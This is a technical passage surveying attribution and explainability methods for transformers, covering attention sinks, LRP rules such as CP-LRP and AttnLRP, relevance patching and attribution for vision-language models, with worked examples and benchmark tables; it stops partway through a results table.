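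Registers removed the bright spots from DINOv2-G's attention maps and raised its accuracy from 86.9% to 87.3%. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) removes the outliers without retraining by editing the neurons that produce them. But a cleaner map isn't necessarily more informative. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that the classification token may attend mainly to the registers, in which case its attention to the patches explains little. Accumulating attention across layers should help because it can follow content from a patch through a register to the classification token.

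### Attention sinks

Language models have a related problem. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so the head must attend to something even when no token has useful information. That attention often goes to an attention sink, a token near the start of the text whose value vector is close to zero, so the attention has little effect.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, looked for sinks among the image tokens of ten vision-language models, using questions about small objects whose positions were known. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object and got at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly over the image. In seven of the models, sinks got 24% to 81% of the attention within the image in the layer where they were strongest.

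Zhang and colleagues found that the keys of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the key of the sink in the text. They removed the component in that direction from the sinks' keys and compared the attention maps before and after.

| Model | Attention within the image held by sinks | Top image token on the object, before | Top image token on the object, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 0% | 47% |
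| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 0% | 72% |
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 0% | 16% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 63% | 1% | 0% |

In the first three models and Qwen3-VL-4B, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, even though the maps changed greatly. The attention returned to the sink in the text rather than moving to the object, which became the brightest spot only because the other sinks had dimmed. This is strong evidence that the original bright spots had little to do with the answers. They also caused practical errors. When Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B's attention map to choose which part of a picture to enlarge, the crop missed the object in 78% of cases with the original map and in 10% with the cleaned one.

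Gemma-4 differs because most of its layers can attend only to nearby tokens. Question tokens often can't attend to the sink in the text, so some image tokens act as sinks instead. These image tokens have value vectors of ordinary size, and removing their sink component changed the model's outputs, so they can't be dismissed as unused.

Sinks can also make the maps nearly identical for every input. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot controller whose attention fell on the same few cells of all three camera images in every frame. The average maps of different episodes had a correlation of 0.97. After its developers added registers and dedicated sinks, the attention followed the objects and the grippers. They made several changes at once, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

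These measurements concern raw attention, and the evidence on gradient-weighted maps is mixed. *DEX-AR* (2026) reports that the gradients for a given word, such as "cat", are negligible at the bright background tokens, so its gradient-based maps suppress them. But *LeGrad* (2024) shows maps from Chefer's method with artefacts similar to those in raw attention. Both papers rely on example pictures rather than measurements. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) also found by eye that rollout with gradients often highlighted irrelevant background in pictures of blood cells and breast tissue.

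The gradient formula suggests why the results may differ. Since ∂y/∂Aᵢⱼ is proportional to the value vector vⱼ, a sink with a value vector near zero gets a score near zero, however much attention it receives. A background patch, such as a piece of empty wall, has a substantial value vector if it stores information about the whole image, and the model may well use that information. Gradient weighting would then correctly keep the patch's score high, and the heatmap would still highlight the background.

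## Relevance rules for attention, normalisation and position

LRP's basic rules cover weighted sums and functions with a single input. A transformer also normalises each token's vector, applies softmax to the matching scores, and multiplies matrices computed from the input, such as attention weights and values. On these operations, the basic rules lose relevance, double it or let it grow without limit.

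### Where the basic rules fail

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by the standard deviation. Doubling every number in the vector leaves the result unchanged, so the slope in that direction is zero and the gradient-times-input scores sum to zero. For example, the vector (5, 2, −1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.45, so the first number of the result is (5 − 2)/2.45 = 1.22. The table divides this 1.22 among the three inputs.

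| Input | Gradient times input | Same, with the standard deviation held constant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 | 1.36 |
| 2 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| −1 | −0.07 | 0.14 |
| Sum | 0 | 1.22 |

In practice, normalisation layers add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so a little relevance remains. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove in *XAI for Transformers* that the remaining share is c/(c + variance), where c is the constant. With a typical c of 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 1, the share is about one millionth.

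Products have the opposite problem, because gradient times input counts their value twice. If y = a × b, the slope for a is b, so a gets the full value of y, and so does b. Achtibat and colleagues prove that the epsilon rule also doubles the total when it is applied to each matrix in a product with the other treated as fixed weights. Ali and colleagues show that the error in a complete attention head varies with the covariance between the matching scores and the tokens' vectors, so some heads get too much weight in the map and others too little.

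Softmax outputs weights of 1/N even when all N scores are zero, so part of each weight doesn't come from any score. Some earlier rules still passed all the relevance back to the scores. A score of zero could then receive relevance, and the next step backwards would divide by zero. When Achtibat and colleagues tried two such rules on LLaMa 2-7b with a question about Mount Everest, the relevances reached ±10¹⁵ and the heatmaps looked like random noise.

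### CP-LRP: attention weights as constants

Ali and colleagues hold the attention weights and the standard deviation constant during the backward pass. With fixed weights, the output of attention is an ordinary weighted sum of the values, so LRP's basic rule applies. The method is now called CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

The method of Ali and colleagues is easy to program. One marks the attention weights and normalisation standard deviations as constants, then computes gradient times input. The model's output stays the same, and the backward pass is usually a little faster because it has fewer gradients to compute. The method beat raw attention, rollout and Chefer's gradient-weighted method in most of Ali and colleagues' perturbation tests, which covered film reviews, tweets, handwritten digits and molecules.

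The drawback of CP-LRP is that queries and keys get no relevance, although they determine where the model attends. Suppose the word "colour" attends to a red patch and a patch of sky with scores of 2 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the red patch has a value of 1 and the sky patch has a value of 0, the output is 0.88. CP-LRP assigns all 0.88 to the red patch's value and none to the word, although setting the word's query to zero would make both weights 0.5 and reduce the output to 0.5.

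### AttnLRP: relevance for queries and keys

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, also passes relevance through the attention weights. Its rule for softmax is

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σ Rⱼ)

where xᵢ is a matching score, sᵢ is the attention weight that softmax computes from it, and Rᵢ is the relevance that has arrived at that weight. The rule comes from a Taylor expansion at the actual input, which makes it the same as gradient times input for this one operation. The rest of the relevance goes to a bias term, which stands for the part of softmax's output that no score caused.

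If the scores are 2 and 0 and the first weight has a relevance of 1, the first score gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24. The second gets 0 because its value is 0, and the bias term absorbs the other 0.76. If the relevance of 1 is on the second weight instead, the first score gets 2 × (0 − 0.88) = −1.76, because a higher first score lowers the second weight. When attention is very concentrated, almost no relevance reaches the scores. With scores of 10 and 0 and the relevance on the first weight, the first score gets only 0.0005.

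For a matrix product O = AV, AttnLRP first divides the relevance of each output among the products AⱼᵢVᵢₚ that add up to it, in proportion to their size. It then splits each product's relevance equally between its two factors, so that an attention weight receives

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ × Rⱼₚ / (2Oⱼₚ)

where the sum runs over the components p of the value vector. The equal split is the Shapley value of a product with a baseline of zero, since a product is zero unless all its factors are present. The same rule divides the relevance of a matching score between query and key. For normalisation, relevance passes unchanged through the division by the standard deviation, which gives the same scores as holding it constant.

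In the example with the word "colour", the two methods divide the output of 0.88 as follows.

| Recipient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| value of the red patch | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| key of the red patch | 0 | 0.05 |
| query of the word "colour" | 0 | 0.05 |
| softmax's bias term | 0 | 0.34 |

Removing the word's query lowers the output by 0.38. AttnLRP gives the word some credit, but much less than that, and leaves over a third of the output unassigned.

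### The tests of 2024

Achtibat and colleagues deleted inputs once lowest-scoring first and once highest-scoring first, then measured the area between the two output curves, where a larger area is better. They tested the vision transformer ViT-B-16 on 3,200 ImageNet pictures. They tested LLaMa 2-7b on 4,000 texts from IMDB, where it judged film reviews, and 4,000 from Wikipedia, where it predicted the next word.

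| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMa 2, IMDB | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Kernel SHAP | 4.71 | not run | not run |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | not run | not run |
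| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP scored highest in every column, but the new attention rules contributed little to its lead on images. Replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule in the layers outside attention raised CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP scored only 0.13 higher. The gap was also small on two larger vision transformers, where AttnLRP scored 7.17 and 6.06 and CP-LRP with the gamma rule scored 6.97 and 5.99. Achtibat and colleagues suggest skipping softmax when propagating relevance through vision models if speed matters.

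The gamma rule also needs tuning. The researchers chose γ = 0.25 for the convolution that cuts the image into patches and 0.05 for most other linear layers, because these values did best in the same kind of deletion test. They also tuned several competing methods, and they warn that other models may need different values. Kernel SHAP was at a disadvantage because it scored about 100 superpixels and could not rank the pixels inside them.

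The new rules matter more for language models. On Wikipedia, using them only in attention raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49, and using them in the feed-forward networks as well raised it to 10.93. LLaMa 2's feed-forward networks multiply two computed vectors, a design called gating, and the equal split applies there too. CP-LRP's original description doesn't cover gating, so Achtibat and colleagues chose to treat one of the two vectors as constant.

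They also asked the language model Mixtral 8x7b questions about short texts. The highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer in 50% of cases with CP-LRP and 96% with AttnLRP. Of this 46-point gain, 20 points came from attention and 26 from gating and the router, the part of Mixtral that chooses which feed-forward networks process a token. On Flan-T5-XL, which has no router, the rates were 91% and 94%. These figures measure plausibility, since a model may use other parts of the text to find the answer.

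### Cost compared with perturbation

AtMan runs the model once per token, while AttnLRP needs one forward and one backward pass regardless of the number of tokens. However, AttnLRP has to keep the internal values of every layer in memory. Checkpointing reduces this memory use by storing only some of the values and recomputing the others when needed.

| Method | Passes through the model | Extra memory |
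|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP with checkpointing | two forward, one backward | grows with the square root of the number of layers |
| One perturbation per token | one forward per token | constant |

For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, perturbation needs 4,096 forward passes, while relevance propagation needs three passes in total. A backward pass usually takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so perturbation takes roughly a thousand times as much computation as relevance propagation. For an image of 196 patches, it takes about fifty times as much.

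Perturbation can be a better choice than LRP when memory is limited. On a machine with four 40-gigabyte graphics cards, Achtibat and colleagues could explain a 70-billion-parameter LLaMa 2 at 4,096 tokens by perturbation, whereas LRP ran out of memory even with checkpointing. They also had to turn off FlashAttention, a common way of speeding up attention, because their methods need the attention weights, which FlashAttention doesn't store.

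### Relevance for position

A patch can affect the prediction through its position as well as its content. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier LRP methods for transformers have no rule for position, and they add rules for the common ways of encoding it.

In the simplest case, the model adds a position vector to each token's vector. The epsilon rule divides the relevance of each component of the sum between the two vectors in proportion to their values. If an image patch contributes 3 to a component and its position contributes 1, a relevance of 2 splits into 1.5 for the patch and 0.5 for the position. A method that reports only the patch's share drops the 0.5, so the scores no longer add up to the output.

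Llama, Qwen and Gemma use rotary encoding instead. In every layer, it rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so that the matching score of two tokens depends on the distance between them. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as another matrix product and give it half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. This works with AttnLRP but not with CP-LRP, which assigns no relevance to queries and keys. A token's final score is the sum of the positive relevance of its content and of its position in every layer.

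The new rules helped moderately in tests on language models. For LLaMa 2-7b on IMDB, the area under the output curve was 0.779 for AttnLRP and 0.796 with position included. Position alone reached 0.771, almost as high as AttnLRP's scores for content. However, when Bakish and colleagues didn't keep each layer's positive relevance separate, the combined score fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP. The gain on this measure therefore depends on both including position and how the relevance is added up. Without the negative parts, the map also can't show evidence against the prediction, and its scores no longer sum to the output.

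The results for vision are mixed. Bakish and colleagues tested three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, with either the predicted class or the correct class as the target.

| Model and target | Lowest first, AttnLRP (higher is better) | Lowest first, with position | Highest first, AttnLRP (lower is better) | Highest first, with position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, predicted | 52.2 | 55.0 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
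| Base, correct | 47.5 | 50.2 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Small, predicted | 50.7 | 53.5 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Small, correct | 45.1 | 47.9 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| Tiny, predicted | 43.8 | 50.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Tiny, correct | 37.5 | 42.6 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

Adding positional relevance always improved the result when masking started with the lowest-scoring pixels, but worsened it in three of six cases when masking started with the highest-scoring ones. The test isn't well suited to positional relevance, because masking a patch's pixels leaves its position vector in place.

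In the maps, position relevance covers more of the object, while AttnLRP picks out scattered patches. Agreement with outlines drawn by people rose slightly, from 72.2% to 72.7% of pixels for the base model. With position relevance, a patch may be bright because of where it is rather than what it shows.

### The same function with different maps

Leave-one-out scores depend only on the function a network computes, a property called implementation invariance. LRP's rules for linear layers lack this property, and You et al. prove that AttnLRP's rule for products lacks it too.

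Their example is again x₁ × x₂ × x₃, with inputs 2, 3 and 4 and an output of 24. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the rule first splits the 24 equally between x₁x₂ and x₃, then splits the 12 for x₁x₂ equally between x₁ and x₂, so x₃ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If the network computes x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
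| AttnLRP, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Shapley values, baseline zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The equal split matches the Shapley values only if the rule is applied to all three factors at once. If it is applied to two factors at a time, one factor's score can be twice another's just because of the order of multiplication.

This can happen in practice with linear attention, a faster variant that leaves out softmax. Its output is QKᵀV, and a program can multiply either QKᵀ or KᵀV first. In the first order, the values get half the relevance and the queries and keys a quarter each. In the second, the queries get half and the keys and values a quarter each. You et al. built both versions of a handwritten-digit classifier with the same weights. The two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated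 gradients gave identical maps for both versions, but those maps had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so a method can pass the invariance test and still be inaccurate.

In ordinary attention, softmax comes between the two multiplications and fixes their order, so the experiment doesn't apply directly. You et al. suggest that propagation could treat a whole attention block as one operation, but they don't develop such a rule.

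### Agreement with leave-one-out

You and colleagues also compared both methods with leave-one-out on BERT, a 12-layer language model. The SST dataset contains single sentences from film reviews, and the IMDB dataset contains whole reviews. The table also gives the area between the two deletion curves, where higher values are again better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion area, SST | Deletion area, IMDB |
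|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does, but on IMDB there is practically no difference. You et al. think this may be because the words in longer texts are more correlated.

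They then switched individual layers from AttnLRP's attention rules to CP-LRP's. Agreement improved most in the middle and later layers, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 on SST. They blame AttnLRP's softmax rule, which approximates softmax by its slope and so misses the large effect of removing a token. This is plausible, but the switch also removes the equal split of relevance between attention weights and values, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

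AttnLRP can reasonably be defended on the grounds that leave-one-out is an imperfect standard, since it gives too little credit to redundant inputs. The effect is large in the table, where deleting IMDB words in the order of their leave-one-out scores gave an area of 3.14, less than half of what either LRP method reached. A low correlation with leave-one-out may therefore even count in a map's favour.

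The way You and colleagues removed words, by masking each one in the attention, may also favour CP-LRP. In the example of the word "colour", masking the red patch lowers the head's output from 0.88 to 0. CP-LRP gives the patch exactly 0.88, while AttnLRP gives it 0.49 for value and key together. BERT also lacks the gated feed-forward networks that give AttnLRP much of its advantage.

The critics can answer that the case for AttnLRP rests on deletion tests, which start by removing the top-ranked word and measuring the effect, just as a leave-one-out test would for that word. Both kinds of test also run the model on texts with words missing. On IMDB, CP-LRP did better than AttnLRP in the deletion test as well, scoring 6.75 against 6.36.

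The correlations on BERT don't show which method is more faithful. The proof about products supports firmer conclusions because it needs no reference scores. Differences that come from the order of multiplication don't help someone who wants to know how the inputs affect the output. They may be acceptable to someone studying the internal computation, because two networks that compute the same function can have different components.

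### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues avoid removing inputs by using a task with a known grammatical answer. A language model chooses between the singular and plural forms of a verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". The target output is the logit of the chosen form minus the logit of the other, and a good map should highlight the verb's subject, "keys". They built datasets of about 29,000 examples from real sentences and kept only those the model got right.

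They added a third method, ALTI-Logit, which breaks the logit into contributions from each layer's attention and feed-forward network. Like CP-LRP, it holds attention weights constant, but it doesn't trace the feed-forward contributions any further back. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
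| BERT-base | not available | 69% | 78% | 8% |
| BERT-large | not available | 56% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT2-small | 87% | 74% | 71% | 28% |
| GPT2-XL | 89% | 82% | 78% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69% | 69% | 88% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61% | 75% | 89% | 24% |

The best method depends on the model family, and Arras and colleagues can't explain why. Gating, which Llama has and GPT-2 doesn't, can't be the whole reason, because AttnLRP also did better on BERT, which has no gating either. The result for BERT-base also points in the opposite direction from You and colleagues' comparison with leave-one-out. On BERT-base, the size of the plain gradient did as well as AttnLRP, at 78%.

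The grammatical subject is a better reference than a person's impression of a map, since a model that gets the verb right has probably used the subject. But the model may also have used other words that agree in number, and this test would count the scores on those words as errors.

Arras and colleagues also simplified the software by showing that AttnLRP, like CP-LRP, is gradient times input on a slightly altered network. The altered network computes half of each product normally and treats the other half as a constant, which halves the gradients and leaves the output unchanged. Their version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original program.

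### Scoring parts inside the model

LRP computes relevance for every internal value on the way to the input, so it can also rank layers, heads and neurons. Activation patching is a direct way to check these rankings. It runs the model on a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Anna gave a book to", where the answer is "Tom", and on a version with the names swapped. It then copies one component's value from the second run into the first and records the change in the output. The copied value comes from a real sentence, so the method needs no blank or masked input, but it does need a separate run for every component.

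A cheaper approximation, attribution patching, multiplies the difference between the component's two values by the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the difference but replace the gradient with LRP's coefficient, which is the component's relevance divided by its value:

score = (value in the second run − value in the first run) × LRP coefficient

Relevance patching (RelP) takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total for all components. It treats attention weights and standard deviations as constants, as CP-LRP does, and splits the relevance of gated products equally, as AttnLRP does.

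Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences, in eight language models of up to 7 billion parameters. For the outputs of the feed-forward networks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. LRP's rules can therefore give accurate scores where plain gradients fail. This is the best evidence for using the rules in transformers, because it compares the scores with measured changes inside the model.

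The gains were smaller for the outputs of attention. One reason may be that RelP holds the attention weights constant, so it assigns no relevance to a component for changing where a later layer attends. The sentences followed a few fixed templates and had one-word answers, so the result may not hold for longer texts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses RelP in the reverse direction, copying values from the original sentence into the run on the altered one.

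### Revisions since late 2025

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) argues that researchers can't keep writing an LRP rule for every new type of layer, since there is no limit to the number of types. Its method, DynamicLRP, instead defines rules for the basic operations that make up all layers.

In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to vision transformers that merge neighbouring patches between stages, such as Swin. They use one rule for each of four types of operation: linear maps, products of computed values, normalisation or gating, and rearrangement. AttnLRP has no rules for merging patches, so software uses plain gradients there instead, and a single normalisation layer without a rule can reduce the relevance to zero. In five such networks, they found that the relevance either vanished deep inside the network or grew to several times the output.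 The maps still highlighted the right object, because scores that sum to zero still have a maximum. Comparing the sum of a map's scores with the output reveals the error even when the map looks right.

Nishankar and colleagues chose CP-LRP's rule for attention. In their tests, it kept 82% of the relevance, while AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 29%. On ViT-B, the softmax rule placed the brightest pixel on the object more often, but its conservation error was more than twice as large. They conclude that AttnLRP's map isn't a true decomposition of the logit. Achtibat and colleagues would attribute the missing relevance to the bias term. In either case, the visible scores can't be read as shares of the whole output.

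In some models, the choice of attention rule hardly matters. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) replaced AttnLRP's attention rule with CP-LRP's in a model that predicts how cells respond to interventions. The rankings from the two rules had correlations of 0.999 and 0.946, depending on which cells the scores covered.

Both approaches remain in use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists DAVE (2026) among the methods that hold attention weights constant. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) instead uses AttnLRP's rules to score the tokens of multimodal language models.

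## Attribution for models that write answers about images

AttnLRP and the earlier methods each explain a single number. A written answer such as "The bus is red" has a probability for each token, so the user has to choose which probability to explain and how to treat the earlier words.

### Which words to explain

The simplest way to get comparable scores is to let the model write its answer once and then keep that text fixed. To measure the effect of hiding a region, one gives the model the altered picture, the question and the original answer, and records the probability of each answer token. Each altered picture takes only one run, because the model processes all the given tokens in parallel.

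Most of these probabilities depend little on the picture. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* compares each token's log-probability given the original picture with its log-probability given a fully blurred one. The probabilities for the bus might be as follows.

| Token | Original picture | Blurred picture | Difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
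| bus | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| is | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| red | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 |

The average of the four probabilities falls by only about a quarter, although the probability of "red" falls by almost nine tenths. The paper therefore keeps only the tokens whose difference exceeds a threshold and explains the sum of their log-probabilities. It always leaves out the first token, which often determines how the rest of the sentence is built.

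Even tokens within the same name can depend on the image to different degrees. In one example, LLaVA-1.5's answer names Leonardo da Vinci as the creator of a painting. Once the fixed answer contains the first token of "Leonardo", the remaining tokens of the name stay likely even when the picture is blurred. A map for the last token would wrongly suggest that the model's answer hardly depended on the painting.

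The same comparison shows whether a heatmap of the image is worth drawing, since a heatmap will have a brightest spot even when the answer depends little on the image. On MMVP, a benchmark of pictures that CLIP confuses, blurring the whole picture lowered the answer's probability by less than 30% for a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's answers. The same was true of only 3.3% of the answers from Cambrian, a model with several vision encoders.

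### Earlier words as inputs

Each word the model writes becomes an input for the next, so earlier words can affect the image map for a later one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, show a caption that mentions a plate and then a fork, where the map for "fork" also highlights areas that belong to "plate". They first compute a map for each word by taking the dot product of each image token's final vector with the output weights for that word. They then subtract s × E from this map, where E is a weighted average of the maps for earlier words and s is the scale that minimizes the sum of squares of the difference.

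Suppose the map for "fork" has a score of 4 on the plate and 3 on the fork, while E has 5 and 1. Then s = (4 × 5 + 3 × 1)/(5² + 1²) = 0.88, and the subtraction leaves −0.42 on the plate and 2.12 on the fork. Negative scores become zero, so only the fork stays bright.

The cleaner map is not necessarily more faithful. If the model wrote "fork" partly because forks often lie next to plates, the plate is real evidence, and the subtraction removes it. Li and colleagues measure overlap with object outlines, which they describe as a test of plausibility. They reject perturbation tests because altering the picture changes the text, but this objection doesn't apply when the answer is fixed. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) also treats the overlap with earlier words as interference.

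### One map for the whole answer

Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2024) built *LVLM-Interpret*, an interactive tool that shows raw attention and a version of Chefer's gradient-weighted map for each generated token. In one example, LLaVA said that the door of a garbage truck was open or closed depending on how they phrased the question, and the text had more relevance than the image in the maps. In another, they edited the colour of a man's shirt in the image. LLaVA's answer changed to match, and the image had more relevance than the text. The changed answers are better evidence than the maps here because they show directly what the model responded to.

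*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) combines the maps of all generated tokens into one. The method also builds on gradient-weighted attention, but gives more weight to heads and layers with strong gradients and to later layers. For the image map, each token's weight is proportional to its probability times its average relevance to the prompt. If "red" has probability 0.9 and prompt relevance 0.4, and "is" has probability 0.99 and prompt relevance 0.1, then "red" gets 78% of their combined weight.

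On Qwen2.5-VL 32B, GLIMPSE's maps had a rank correlation of 0.25 with maps of human attention. Chefer's method reached 0.17 when Shen applied it to the last 12 layers and −0.15 when he applied it to all of them. GLIMPSE was also ahead in deletion and insertion tests, though the human maps did slightly better in both. Without GLIMPSE's preference for later layers, its correlation fell to −0.17.

Giving less weight to improbable words improves the overall map, but it can hide the evidence for a word that a user might want to check. In one answer, the model listed noodles that were not in the picture, and GLIMPSE gave the word little weight because the model had assigned it a low probability.

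### Image patches in a joint ranking

Both problems are harder when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because hundreds of words may come between the picture and the answer. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues argue that existing methods fail on such models in two ways, and propose a method called VTRACE.

Attribution methods that rank text tokens and image patches together can wrongly favor the text. For a picture in which the model correctly counted two dogs, two recent methods, IFR and FlashTrace, put no image patches among the ten highest-scoring tokens. Most of those tokens were option letters, punctuation and words from the question. VTRACE put seven patches in its top ten.

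A low rank for a single patch isn't always a mistake. If many patches show the same dog, each may matter little, just as each of ten red patches gets a small Shapley value. The question's tokens may also contain image content by the time the model answers. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, warn that as the language model mixes information across tokens, it can move information from image tokens to text tokens and weaken the tie between an image token and its own patch.

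Attribution methods also miss evidence that reaches the answer through intermediate words. In one picture, an officer's cap was important evidence that influenced the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 patches. Following the single strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd.

### How VTRACE scores pairs of tokens

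VTRACE first scores how much each token i contributes directly to each later token j. In every layer, attention adds a vector Δⱼ to token j. Token i's part of this is its attention weight times fᵢ, its value vector after the layer's output matrix. VTRACE subtracts from fᵢ the average over all input tokens of the same kind, image or text, which leaves what distinguishes this patch from other patches or this word from other words. With f̃ᵢ for the result, the direct weight is

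Wᵢⱼ = average over layers of [Σ αⱼᵢ f̃ᵢ · Δⱼ]⁺ / ‖Δⱼ‖

where the sum runs over heads, αⱼᵢ is the attention that token j gives to token i, and the plus sign turns negative totals into zero. The map therefore can't show evidence against the answer. *DeltaTrace* (2026) aims at signed scores for language models that reason in text.

Next, VTRACE divides W by its largest entry and adds up paths of every length:

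R = gW + g²W² + g³W³ + … = (I − gW)⁻¹ − I

W² contains all paths with one intermediate token, W³ contains all paths with two, and g sets the weight given to longer paths. The sum has finitely many nonzero terms because tokens only influence later tokens.

Take a patch, a word of the reasoning and the answer, with g = 1. After the division, the patch has a direct weight of 0.05 on the answer and 0.5 on the word, and the word has a weight of 0.8 on the answer. In that order, the matrices are

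W = [[0, 0.5, 0.05], [0, 0, 0.8], [0, 0, 0]]

R = [[0, 0.5, 0.45], [0, 0, 0.8], [0, 0, 0]]

The patch's total is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45, nine times its direct weight.

A token's score is (1 + incoming) × outgoing, where outgoing is its total in R towards the tokens being explained and incoming is the total it receives from earlier tokens. The patch has an outgoing total of 0.45, so it scores 0.45 if it receives nothing from earlier tokens. If an earlier patch contributes 0.2 to it, its score rises to 0.54, although its own effect on the answer is the same.

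### What the sum over paths leaves out

The number of paths from a patch to the answer doubles with every token between them, so a patch's total depends heavily on its position. If every pair of tokens had a weight of 0.05, a patch with 100 tokens between it and the answer would have a total of 0.05 × 1.05¹⁰⁰ = 6.6, while a patch with ten would have a total of 0.08. In these experiments the picture comes before the question, so including longer paths tends to favour image tokens whether or not the model relied on them.

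Averaging W over layers also loses the order of the layers. The sum can join a step from patch to word in layer 20 to a step from word to answer in layer 3, although layer 3 runs first. Information from layer 20 can reach layer 3 only if the model writes a word and then takes that word as input.

Yuan and colleagues have evidence that the longer paths help. The image's share of the answer's credit rose from 0.7% with direct weights to 1.6% with paths of up to two steps, 6.2% with up to eight and 8.5% with all of them. When they ranked image patches and question tokens separately, longer paths improved deletion and insertion scores for both. The image's early position can't explain why patches were ranked better against each other. Adding the same sum to IFR improved it too.

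### Rescaling image scores by measured effects

Finally, VTRACE multiplies all image scores by one number so that the image and text totals have the same ratio as their Shapley values. To compute these values, it replaces the image, the question or both with padding tokens and measures how far the log-probability of the fixed response falls each time. It then divides the joint fall between image and text by two-player Shapley values. Suppose the falls are 30 for the image, 20 for the text and 60 for both. The image gets (30 + 60 − 20)/2 = 35 and the text gets 25, a ratio of 1.4. If the image scores add up to 2 and the text scores to 10, VTRACE multiplies every image score by 7, which gives totals of 14 and 10.

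The image's share in the final map therefore comes from three extra runs with masked inputs rather than from tracing paths, and a reader can't use the map to confirm it. Like those runs, the joint deletion and insertion tests measure how the likelihood of the same response changes when inputs are masked, so rescaling gives VTRACE information close to what the tests measure. But the advantage is small. Without rescaling, the joint insertion area fell from 0.610 to 0.602 and the deletion area rose from 0.187 to 0.200. Removing the longer paths changed the insertion and deletion areas more, to 0.470 and 0.273.

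### The tests on six benchmarks

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven methods on six benchmarks of visual reasoning, which include mathematics with diagrams, university-level questions and puzzles. The seven methods were rollout, AttnLRP, IFR, FlashTrace, ReAGent (which replaces words and measures the effect), HETA (which uses second derivatives) and FlowTracer (which treats attention as a flow network). Qwen3-VL-8B wrote one response per question, including its reasoning, and every method was applied to the same responses. The tests blurred image regions and replaced question tokens with padding, in up to 20 steps. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks for five of the eight methods.

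| Method | Image only, insertion (higher is better) | Image only, deletion (lower is better) | Image and text, insertion | Image and text, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 0.509 | 0.454 | 0.375 | 0.331 |
| Rollout | 0.584 | 0.414 | 0.533 | 0.290 |
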